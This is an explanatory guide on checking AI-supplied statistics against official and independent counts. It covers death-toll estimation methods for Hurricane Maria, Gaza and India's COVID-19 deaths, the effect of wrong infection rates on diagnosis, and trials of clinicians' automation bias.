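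The audit can't show how many of the fabricated references came from AI. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as other possible causes. The software's precision was 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. But the researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, and could not check the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier.

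Even so, 4,046 out of 97.1 million checked references is about one in 24,000, so a reference in a published paper is still very likely to be real. Earlier studies cited by Topaz and colleagues found that 30–69% of the references language models generated on biomedical subjects were fabricated. An operator with little time should therefore check the references that an AI system supplies before those in the papers it cites. If a figure will decide a treatment or a budget, the operator should check the reference behind it, whether that reference came from the AI system or from a paper.

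### When AI coded the official statistics

An AI system's agreement with an official figure is weak evidence that the figure is right if the statistical office used a similar system to produce it. France and the United States both use AI to code the causes of some deaths. A company that trains a new system on the published codes will teach it to repeat any mistakes in them.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 deaths are from a certain disease. The office's AI codes 300 of them correctly and assigns the other 200 to other causes. The official codes for the remaining 9,500 deaths are all correct. A company trains its own system on the office's earlier codes. The new system repeats 180 of the 200 mistakes and corrects the other 20. It also miscodes 100 deaths from other causes, but never as deaths from this disease.

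| | Compared with the official codes | Compared with the true causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths coded differently | 120 | 280 |
| Apparent accuracy | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| The system's count for the disease (320) | 7% too high | 36% too low |

The comparison misses 180 shared mistakes and counts 20 correct answers as errors. It also makes the system appear to overcount deaths from a disease that the system actually undercounts, so a company that trusted the comparison would adjust the system to find even fewer. If the office later trains its own AI on codes that include these mistakes, they may persist for years.

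Using only the deaths that people coded by hand would reduce the circularity, but in France people code mainly the uncertain, rare or important cases, which don't represent all deaths. A fair test needs experts to code a random audit sample without seeing the office's code or the new system's. The company could also test the system on years before the office began to use AI, although coding rules and the wording of certificates may have changed since then.

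### Interrupted data collection

Sometimes there is no new official figure to check an AI system's figure against. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that USAID had funded since 1984, supplied many low-income countries with their main data on child deaths. Interviewers asked women whether each child they had borne was still alive. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid to review its efficiency and consistency with US foreign policy. The programme stopped work, citing the review on its website, and the government ended its contract the following month.

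Domestic data collection was also disrupted. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, which it said would save $1.8 billion a year and reduce bureaucracy. The layoffs that followed on April 1 included the CDC team that ran the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System, a survey of women who have recently given birth. The survey provides evidence about the care and health problems that may lead to maternal deaths, though it doesn't count the deaths themselves. A lapse in government funding also interrupted routine CDC updates, including the weekly flu report, from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

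After a survey stops, statisticians and AI systems can only extend the old trend. Suppose a country's last survey found 60 child deaths per 1,000 births in 2023, after years in which the rate had fallen by 2 a year. An international agency and an AI system both project a rate of 54 for 2026. If clinics have closed and the true rate is 65, the two figures will still agree but both be too low. The operator should therefore check when the rate was last measured, which may be several years before the year of the estimate.

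### What to record when official sources disagree

An operator who finds two official figures should keep both, with enough detail for a colleague to see why they differ. For the county's overdose deaths in 2025, the record might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many treatment places does the county need? |
| AI system's answer | 74 deaths, given on September 14, 2026, with a saved copy of the reply |
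| First official figure | 74 deaths, state health department, provisional, April 2026 |
| Second official figure | 66 deaths, CDC, provisional, August 2026 |
| Counting rules | The state counts deaths that occurred in the county, and CDC counts deaths of its residents |
| Reason for the difference | Place of residence, confirmed by the state's registrar |
| Known legal or method changes | None found |
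| Figure used | 66, because the treatment places are for residents |
| Next check | When CDC publishes final data for 2025 |

If nobody has confirmed the reason, it should be recorded as "unknown", because the next person to copy the record can easily mistake a plausible guess for a fact.

Some differences remain unexplained. If both pages were described as counting residents and the registrar couldn't account for the gap, the official could work through the decision with each figure. In a county of 200,000 people, 66 deaths is a rate of 33 per 100,000 and 74 is a rate of 37. If the state gives extra money to counties with rates above 30, the county qualifies either way and the official can proceed. If the threshold is 35, the county qualifies only with the higher figure, and the official should report both to the state instead of choosing one.

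## Checking a death toll against independent counts

The county official was choosing between two nearly complete counts. But after a hurricane, in a war or during a pandemic, the official record may leave out a large share of the dead. Researchers then estimate the total by matching names on separate lists of the dead, asking a sample of households who has died, or comparing registered deaths with the number expected in normal times. An operator can check an AI system's death toll against any of these estimates, but each method has its own typical errors.

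### Matching two lists of names

Suppose an AI system reads news reports and obituaries and compiles a list of 600 people who died in a flood. The civil register has 500 flood deaths, and 300 names are on both lists. Together, the lists name 800 different people. A dual-system estimate uses the overlap to work out how many people died in total, including those on neither list:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of names on both, and N is the estimated total. In the example, N is 600 × 500 ÷ 300, or 1,000 deaths. The register contains half of the people on the AI system's list. If its 500 names are also half of everyone who died, there were 1,000 deaths.

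| | In the register | Not in the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI system's list | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not on the AI system's list | 200 | 200 (estimated) | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The estimate depends heavily on correct matching. If different spellings hide 30 of the 300 true matches, m falls to 270 and the estimate rises to 1,111. If the software instead wrongly matches 30 pairs of different people, the estimate falls to 909. Entering 60 people twice on the AI system's list would raise it to 1,100. Each of these errors shifts the original estimate by more than its 95% margin of about 50 deaths, which accounts only for chance.

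The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that people on one list are no more likely than others to be on the other. In practice, a death in a town with a hospital and a newspaper is more likely to be on both lists than a death in a remote village. Suppose 500 people died in towns and 500 in villages:

| | Deaths | On the AI system's list | In the register | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
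| Towns | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| Villages | 500 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 390 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap is now 390, so the formula gives 769 deaths, which is 231 too few. Calculating towns and villages separately gives 500 each, which adds up to the correct total. This works only if researchers know which characteristic makes people likely to be on both lists. If the AI system instead searched mainly for deaths that the register had missed, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

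### What a third list adds

A third list can show whether the other two are independent. Suppose a charity collects 200 names from burial grounds across the flooded area, and that towns and villages are fairly represented. The charity's list would overlap with the others like this:

| People on the charity's list | In the register | Not in the register |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI system's list | 78 | 42 |
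| Not on the AI system's list | 22 | 58 |

The register includes 65% of the 120 people who are on both the charity's list and the AI system's list, but only 27.5% of the other 80 people on the charity's list. These percentages would be about equal if the AI system's list and the register were independent, so the estimate of 769 must be too low. Researchers can instead combine those two lists into one list of 710 different people. The combined list includes 142 of the charity's 200 names, which gives an estimate of 710 × 200 ÷ 142, or 1,000.

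In practice, third lists are rarely that independent, so researchers fit several statistical models, each of which allows different pairs of lists to overlap more or less than chance would predict. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used this approach because two of its lists drew on social media. No model can reliably estimate deaths that had no chance of appearing on any list, and the study's researchers acknowledge that all of its lists may have had too little coverage to find deaths in smaller towns and outlying regions.

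### Matching lists in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after a Hamas-led attack killed more than 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025) estimated how many people in Gaza had died of injuries by June 30, 2024. They matched three sources: the Gaza health ministry's hospital lists, the ministry's online survey, and obituaries on social media. They removed duplicates and kept only deaths that relatives, morgues or the hospital had confirmed, as Jamaluddine told AFP in an article in The Journal.

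The researchers averaged several models and estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths for the same period, according to *Gaza*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). If the estimate is right, the ministry's count left out 41% of the deaths.

The 26,383 deaths missing from the ministry's count of 37,877 are 41% of the estimated 64,260 deaths and 70% of the ministry's count. The Lancet's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, wrongly describes the estimate as "41% higher" than the ministry's count. An AI system that took this literally and added 41% to 37,877 would report about 53,400 deaths, a number that nobody estimated.

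Israel has questioned the Gaza Ministry of Health's death toll because Hamas controls the ministry, while others say the toll is too low because it leaves out people under the rubble. *No evidence of inflated mortality reporting from the Gaza Ministry of Health* compares the ministry's totals for earlier wars with other counts. The ministry's totals differed from United Nations figures by 1.5–3.8%, and from the Israeli Foreign Ministry's figure for 2014 by 8.0%. This record is a reason to trust the ministry, but its hospitals were under much less strain in those wars.

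Jamaluddine and colleagues' estimate is not fully independent of the ministry, which supplied two of the three lists. Invented names on a ministry list would tend to raise the estimate, because they would lengthen the list without adding matches. The estimate also depends on how many obituaries match an official record. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, puts the overlap at 54% in this study (1,721 of 3,190 names), compared with 75% in the group's own earlier analysis. Registration may have become less complete as the war went on, or the two teams may have matched names differently. Other researchers can test this, because Jamaluddine and Checchi (2024) published the data and code in *ZeinaJamaluddine/gaza_mortality_capture_recapture*. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has used the method in several other conflicts and was not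 involved in the study, told AFP that the study had reached "a good estimate".

### Asking households who has died

A mortality survey can estimate a death toll without a list of the dead. Researchers choose areas at random, then households within them, and ask an adult in each household to name everyone who lived there before the disaster and anyone who has died since. They then scale up the deaths in the sample to the whole population.

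Independent counts of deaths can be very uncertain. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and by early December the official death count was 64. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 households in January and February 2018. They estimated 4,645 more deaths than normal from September 20 to December 31, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498.

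The estimate of 4,645 extra deaths comes from a survey that found only 38 deaths after the storm among 9,522 household members, a rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people a year. At the 2016 rate, about 23 deaths would have been expected, so the sample contained about 15 extra deaths. Each person in the sample represented about 319 people in Puerto Rico, and multiplying the unrounded number of extra deaths by 319 gives 4,645. By chance alone, the survey could easily have found 12 more or 12 fewer deaths, which would have changed the estimate by more than 3,800. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a 50% rise in the death rate, not to measure the toll precisely.

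Recomputing the estimate also reveals a problem with the denominator. The methods section lists the 2016 population, about 3.4 million, as the denominator, but the published result and interval fit a population of 3.03 million, the survey's own estimate of Puerto Rico's population. Using 3.4 million would raise the estimate to about 5,200 extra deaths. This difference is small compared with the width of the interval, but it shows that an analyst can sometimes find a discrepancy using only the numbers in a paper.

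A survey can't interview a household in which everyone has died. In the Puerto Rico survey, this made the death rate for people living alone zero by definition. When Kishore and colleagues assumed that people living alone had died at their 2016 rate, and also corrected for the mix of household sizes, the estimate rose to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889). Even that may be too low, because the storm could also have raised the death rate of people living alone. In a war, a single strike can kill an entire family, so surveys can miss some of the worst-hit households.

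Surveys also depend on people remembering deaths and dating them correctly. Kane, in *Detailed Discussion*, points out that the households reported only 18 deaths between January 1 and September 19, 2017, an annual rate of 2.6 per 1,000. The official rate of 8.3 would mean about 57 deaths in that period. He calls the low number almost statistically impossible. The survey found only 56 deaths in all of 2017, fewer than the roughly 79 that the official rate would predict for a year without a hurricane.

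This could bias the estimate in either direction. If relatives mistakenly reported 10 deaths from before the storm as happening after it, the estimate would be about 3,200 too high. If bereaved households had moved away or broken up, the survey would have missed deaths from both periods, and the estimate for the months after the storm could be too low. Kane's criticism therefore gives a reason to doubt the survey's data beyond what the interval reflects, but it doesn't show that the true toll was lower.

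The wording of a question and the proof required can also change the result. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* reanalyses a survey of 1,976 Iraqi households covering violent deaths from the start of the war to June 2011:

| Deaths included | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All violent deaths reported in the household | 200,000 | 140,000–270,000 |
| Only those with a death certificate | 140,000 | 100,000–180,000 |
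| Violent deaths of siblings | 140,000 | 110,000–180,000 |

Counting only deaths with a death certificate excludes false reports, but also real deaths that nobody certified. An AI system can cite the same survey for a toll of 140,000 or 200,000, so the operator needs to know which deaths each number includes.

### The Gaza Mortality Survey and its critics

The Gaza Mortality Survey, whose lead author is Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, estimated deaths without using the health ministry's records. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, an established polling organization, interviewed 2,000 households between December 30, 2024, and January 5, 2025. According to Arab News' *What new research reveals about Gaza's real death toll*, interviewers tracked by GPS asked about the 9,729 members of these households and any newborns.

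The survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths by January 5, 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026). The ministry counted 49,090 over the same period, according to The New Arab's *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll above 75,000 in first 16 months* (2026). If the survey is right, the ministry missed 34.7% of violent deaths, a slightly smaller share than Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated for the first nine months.

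Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, reanalysed the survey's data and concluded that the sample might not represent Gaza's population. Zlochin explains their case in an opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle. One interview team, Gaza9, conducted about 8% of the interviews but recorded roughly a quarter of all the violent deaths. Compared with Gaza as a whole, the households it interviewed were small (an average of 3.7 people rather than 5.5) and had few children (28% of members rather than about half). A second team, Gaza3, recorded about twice the death rate of the remaining teams and interviewed even smaller households.

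The critics also say GPS records show that interviews were clustered along main roads and that teams covered the same areas. Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* adds that two groups of relatives might each have reported the same death, because the war had split many families.

Zlochin's article quotes parts of the survey authors' reply. They say that Gaza9's unusual results were visible early and that they discussed them. They found that three of the areas Gaza9 covered were in shelters that gave preference to bereaved families, and they argue that the results may reflect a real concentration of violence. They also weighted the data to match the known make-up of the population. Zlochin responds that weighting can't correct for a few teams' very different results. He says that in one place Gaza9 found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while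 another team a few buildings away found none.

Excluding the two teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, to less than about 60,000. Zlochin says the gap between this estimate and the ministry's count is within the survey's margin of error. But leaving out teams because they found many deaths can itself bias the estimate, since a representative sample should include some badly hit places. Shelters for bereaved families should be sampled in proportion to the number of people living in them. Deciding whether the survey included too many shelters would require a reliable count of their residents.

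The criticism seriously weakens the case for a precise figure of 75,200, but it doesn't show that the ministry exaggerated the number of deaths. Even the recalculated estimate may be well above the ministry's count. The list-matching study also concluded that there was an undercount, using different data, although it relied on ministry lists. Together, the two studies are better evidence of a substantial undercount than either one alone, but they don't establish its size.

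### Deaths above the expected number

The third method doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular death belongs in the toll. It starts from all deaths, whatever their cause:

Excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Expected deaths, or the baseline, are the deaths that would probably have occurred without the disaster. If a district records 1,300 deaths in a period when 1,000 would be normal, it has 300 excess deaths. These can include indirect deaths, such as those of a dialysis patient who lost electricity or a person whose ambulance could not get through. The excess is a net figure, so it would also be 300 if the disaster caused 340 deaths but prevented 40 traffic deaths by keeping people off the roads.

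Puerto Rico's count of 64 shows why this method is useful. The Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every hurricane-related death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to it. That procedure works best for drownings and injuries. If a man with diabetes died after his insulin spoiled, his death certificate might mention only diabetes. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care, and almost a tenth directly to the hurricane.

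*Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a George Washington University study of all registered deaths commissioned by the Puerto Rican government, found that many doctors did not know how to certify deaths after a disaster. Some were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgment was subjective and they feared liability. The researchers estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290. On August 28, 2018, the governor raised the official toll from 64 to 2,975, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018). An AI system that gives 64 is repeating an outdated official figure.

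### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the same period a year earlier. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports 18,510 deaths in roughly the six months after the hurricane and 16,860 in the same months a year before, a difference of 1,650. This comparison assumes the earlier year was typical and doesn't adjust for people who left Puerto Rico.

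The George Washington University team used monthly data from July 2010 to August 2017 to model how deaths varied with age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality. The team also adjusted for migration, because the population fell by about 8% between September and February, and fewer residents would normally mean fewer deaths. For example, if 14,000 deaths were expected in an unchanged population, and the people who left would have accounted for 500 of them, the baseline falls to 13,500. The estimate of excess deaths then rises by 500 for the same number of registered deaths.

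The adjustment needs care because people who leave are not a random sample. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, those who left and did not return, or were missing, had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. Cutting expected deaths by the full 8% would therefore lower the baseline too much. Puerto Rico's register would also omit anyone who died after moving to the US mainland, even if the hurricane contributed to the death.

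The four figures for Maria measure different things over different periods:

| Deaths | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Official count in early December 2017 | Deaths confirmed as hurricane-related |
| 4,645 (793–8,498) | September 20–December 31, 2017 | Household survey compared with the 2016 death rate |
| 1,650 | About six months after the hurricane | Registered deaths minus those a year earlier |
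| 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | September 2017–February 2018 | Registered deaths minus a modelled baseline |

The 2,975 estimate covers a longer period than the 4,645 estimate, so the gap between them is larger than it looks. But the survey's interval is so wide that the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. The 2,975 estimate deserves more weight because it uses every registered death instead of 38 deaths in a sample. Its main uncertainties are the baseline and the number of people who left, and its narrow interval would not reveal an error in the migration data.

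Excess deaths can also show who remains at risk. The George Washington University study found that people in the least developed municipalities had a 45% higher risk of dying and remained at higher risk until the study ended in February. A health department that relied on the 64 confirmed deaths would have had little reason to keep sending extra help there.

### COVID-19 deaths in India

India's COVID-19 toll shows how the excess-deaths method works when death registration is changing. The official toll is about 533,000. In May 2022, WHO estimated that India had about 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. WHO did not have complete national death data for those years, so it modelled the figure, partly from deaths registered in some states.

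A model of this kind has to assume how the places without data compare with the places that have it. Suppose states that normally account for half of a country's deaths record 1.2 million excess deaths. The national total is 2.4 million if the remaining states were hit equally hard, but 1.8 million if they were hit half as hard. Researchers can estimate the difference from other information, such as reported infections, but poor testing can make that information misleading.

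The Indian government objected to WHO's use of a mathematical model when India had its own registration system, and questioned the quality of the state data. A complete count would be better evidence than a model, but the government did not publish the national registration data for 2021 until May 2025. The data showed a sharp increase in deaths, which Jha (2025), in *2021 Saw 2 Million Extra Deaths, Shows Govt Data*, called the first official confirmation that the toll might have been grossly underestimated.

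Rediff (2025) gives the registered deaths for five years, including those from a later release for 2022:

| Year | Registered deaths |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.95 million |
| 2019 | 7.64 million |
| 2020 | 8.11 million |
| 2021 | 10.22 million |
| 2022 | 8.65 million |

India registered about 18.33 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 together. Adding the two years avoids a false pattern if lockdowns delayed some registrations from 2020 to 2021. How many of these deaths were excess depends on the baseline:

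| Baseline for 2020 and 2021 | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The same total as in 2018 and 2019 | 14.59 million | 3.74 million |
| The 2019 number in both years | 15.28 million | 3.05 million |
| A straight line from 2019 to 2022 | 16.29 million | 2.04 million |
| The 2018–2019 increase continues each year | 17.35 million | 0.98 million |

Scroll.in uses the first baseline and concludes that India may have undercounted COVID-19 deaths by a factor of seven. That baseline includes no normal growth in registered deaths. The last baseline probably includes too much growth, because it assumes that a one-year increase of 690,000 was permanent. The straight line to 2022 is a compromise, but the pandemic may also have raised deaths in 2022, which would make that baseline too high.

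Registered deaths can increase even when no more people die. If a country has 10 million deaths a year and the share it registers rises from 80% to 90%, the register gains a million deaths. That would make an estimate of excess deaths too high, while deaths that nobody registered during the pandemic would make it too low. An AI system that subtracts one year's registrations from another's should say whether the share of deaths registered changed.

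Better registration can't easily explain the peak in 2021, because registered deaths fell by 1.57 million the following year. Registration would have had to improve sharply for one year and then worsen. The drop in deaths is almost three times the official COVID-19 toll. Even the baseline that gives the fewest excess deaths, out of the four, puts them at nearly twice the official toll, although the official toll covers a longer period.

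The toll was also bound to be incomplete because few deaths in India have a medically certified cause. In 2021, doctors certified the cause of only 23% of registered deaths, according to IndiaSpend's *India’s Death Registration Improves, But Cause Of Death Records Still Elusive*. Excess-death counts don't depend on certified causes, but they can't show how many people died of COVID-19 itself and how many died because hospitals were full.

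The registration data strongly support the claim that the official toll was far too low, but they don't confirm WHO's estimate of 4.7 million. Even with the most generous baseline, they fall about a million deaths short of it. Unregistered deaths could account for some or all of that gap, or WHO's model may have overestimated the toll. An AI system misreports these figures if it presents 4.7 million as a count rather than an estimate, or the official toll of 533,000 as everyone the pandemic killed in India.

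### When two death tolls disagree

Before calling either figure wrong, the operator should check whether both cover the same place, period and population and use the same definition of a death. Place matters especially in list matching. Suppose that 100 of the 600 people on the AI system's flood list died in a neighbouring district that the civil register doesn't cover. Their names can't match any in the register, so including them makes the overlap look too small and inflates the estimate. Without them, the estimate is 500 × 500 ÷ 300, or 833 deaths in the district instead of 1,000.

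The other three checks can explain apparent conflicts, or reveal a conflict where two figures seem to agree:

| Check | Figures | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 75,200 and more than 72,200 deaths in Gaza | The survey estimate runs to January 5, 2025, and the reported toll to March 16, 2026 |
| Population | 15 and 39.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year in Gaza | The lower rate covers staff of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and their households, and the higher one everyone in Gaza |
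| Definition | 16,300 and about 8,000 non-violent deaths in Gaza | The higher figure appears to include all such deaths, and the lower one only those above the normal number |

For the survey's period, the ministry's count was about 26,000 lower than the survey's estimate. The two figures in the top row look almost identical because the 72,200 given in *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) includes 14 more months of deaths than the survey covers. An AI system might miss this difference and say that the survey confirms the reported toll.

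The lower rate in the second row comes from a survey of 436 staff households by MSF (2025), a medical charity, which found 0.41 deaths per 10,000 people a day, or about 15 per 1,000 a year. The higher rate, 39.3, is Jamaluddine and colleagues' estimate for deaths from injuries alone, over a shorter period. MSF warns that its result can't represent all of Gaza, partly because medical workers and their families may have better access to healthcare. Its lower rate therefore isn't evidence that Jamaluddine and colleagues' estimate is too high.

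The two figures for non-violent deaths come from reports of the same survey. Cyprus Mail gives 16,300, while PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where one of the survey's authors works, describes about 8,000 as "additional". An operator who wants total deaths should add 16,300 to the 75,200 violent deaths, but one who wants only deaths caused by the war should probably add about 8,000.

Sometimes the figures still disagree after all four checks. The ministry's 49,090 and the survey's 75,200 are both meant to count violent deaths in the same territory, period and population. The operator should then report each figure with its method and the main objection to it. An AI system that combines them into "between 49,090 and 75,200 deaths" has invented a range that neither source gives. The true number could be higher than both figures, because the survey's estimate has a margin of error.

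## Who must verify figures used in medical decisions

A clinician treating a patient has to act on one figure, often within minutes, while a relief agency can report two conflicting death tolls and explain why they differ. If an AI system supplied the clinician's figure, the clinician may be the only person who sees it before treatment starts.

### How a wrong infection rate changes a diagnosis

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to a clinic in May with a fever and a cough, and her rapid influenza test is positive. The doctor's confidence in the result should depend on how common influenza is among the patients who take the test. The doctor asks an AI system, which replies that about 20% of local patients with these symptoms have influenza. The system took that figure from an old page, and it was correct in February, but the share in May is 2.5%.

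The chance that a positive result is right is:

Chance = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Here p is the share of tested patients who have influenza. Suppose the test detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected patients. Among 1,000 patients, the two rates lead to very different conclusions:

| | Rate the AI system gave (20%) | Actual rate in May (2.5%) |
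|---|---|---|
| Patients with influenza | 200 | 25 |
| Correct positive results | 160 | 20 |
| False positive results | 16 | 19.5 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 91% | 51% |

CDC's *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza* gives ranges of 86–93% and 39–56% for the same two rates and specificity. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a specificity of only 95% for these tests, measured against a laboratory test. At 95% specificity, the chance would be 80% with the February rate and 29% with the May rate.

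The wrong rate matters mainly because it can lead a doctor to skip follow-up steps. When influenza is not circulating, CDC's *Interpreting Influenza Testing when Influenza is Not Circulating for Health Care Settings* advises clinicians to consult the health department and to consider confirming a positive rapid test with a molecular one and testing for other infections. A doctor who thinks the result is 91% certain may skip these steps and miss a bacterial pneumonia. Starting an antiviral may still be reasonable, because CDC recommends early treatment whenever the patient's condition calls for it.

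An up-to-date figure can also measure the wrong thing. The share of all residents who have influenza would be far too low, because people with a fever and a cough are more likely than other residents to have it. The share of tests that come back positive would be too high. In the May column, about 4% of tests are positive (39.5 of 1,000), but only 2.5% of the patients are infected. Using 4% in the formula would raise the doctor's estimate from 51% to about 62%.

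Many doctors would not notice that 20% was too high. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training. For a patient with symptoms of pneumonia, their median estimate of the chance of pneumonia before any test was 80%, while the evidence supported 25–42%. An AI system that overstates a rate may therefore seem to confirm what a doctor already believes.

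A correct rate does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians how likely a positive result was to be right for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, using a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 1,000 people, the test would find the one real case and produce about 50 false positives, so a positive result has about a 2% chance of being right. The median answer was 95%, and experienced doctors did no better than trainees. A clinic that checks the infection rate should therefore also use it to calculate how likely a test result is to be right.

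### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Experiments measuring it in medicine have mostly used wrong diagnoses, not wrong infection or death rates. The bias could be stronger for rates, because a doctor can check a diagnosis by examining the patient again but cannot see the local infection rate. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

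*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

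| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted fall in reasoning scores on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

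An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict accuracy in a hospital. But a system that has supplied correct infection rates all winter could earn the same kind of trust before it first uses an outdated page in May.

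Links to sources can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions, first on their own. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their original answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

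In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the system's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

The experiment did not assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the more plausible ones, and 48 cases is a small sample. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who traces figures to their sources. In the influenza case, the link would open a real health department page with 20% on it, which could easily reassure the doctor unless they also checked the date.

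### Why some studies find little harm

Other studies have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to judge whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. The table compares both with the dermatology study:

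| Task | Decisions with AI | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung samples | 5,264 | 477 (9.1%) | 32 (0.6%) |
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 (14.9%) | 23 (3.1%) |
| Proportion of tumour cells | 560 | 29 (5.2%) | 38 (6.8%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from how often the AI was wrong. The lung system was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, so the pathologists had few errors to copy. Under a strict definition, they adopted a harmful AI error 12 times, one-tenth as often as the system was wrong. The dermatology system was wrong on about one in eight of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The rate of harm per decision can therefore be low even when the chance of accepting any particular error is high.

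*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in ordinary practice by comparing the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who had not. Software could hardly tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The comparison provides less evidence about errors because it did not test what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

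For a hospital, both the AI system's error rate and the clinicians' vigilance matter. Suppose clinicians use 10,000 AI-supplied figures a year, 2% of which are wrong, and notice 65% of the errors. That is roughly the rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong answers. About 70 wrong figures would still reach a decision each year, or 280 if the system's error rate were 8%.

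### What helped in the trials

Some evidence supports warning physicians about specific answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the two aids because the group received both.

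The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Its colour came from the average rating of three models from different developers. Those models probably found it fairly easy to spot errors that researchers had inserted into otherwise sound text. ChatGPT's own errors are harder to spot because other models often share them. If all three models had read the same February page, the light beside the 20% influenza rate would have been green.

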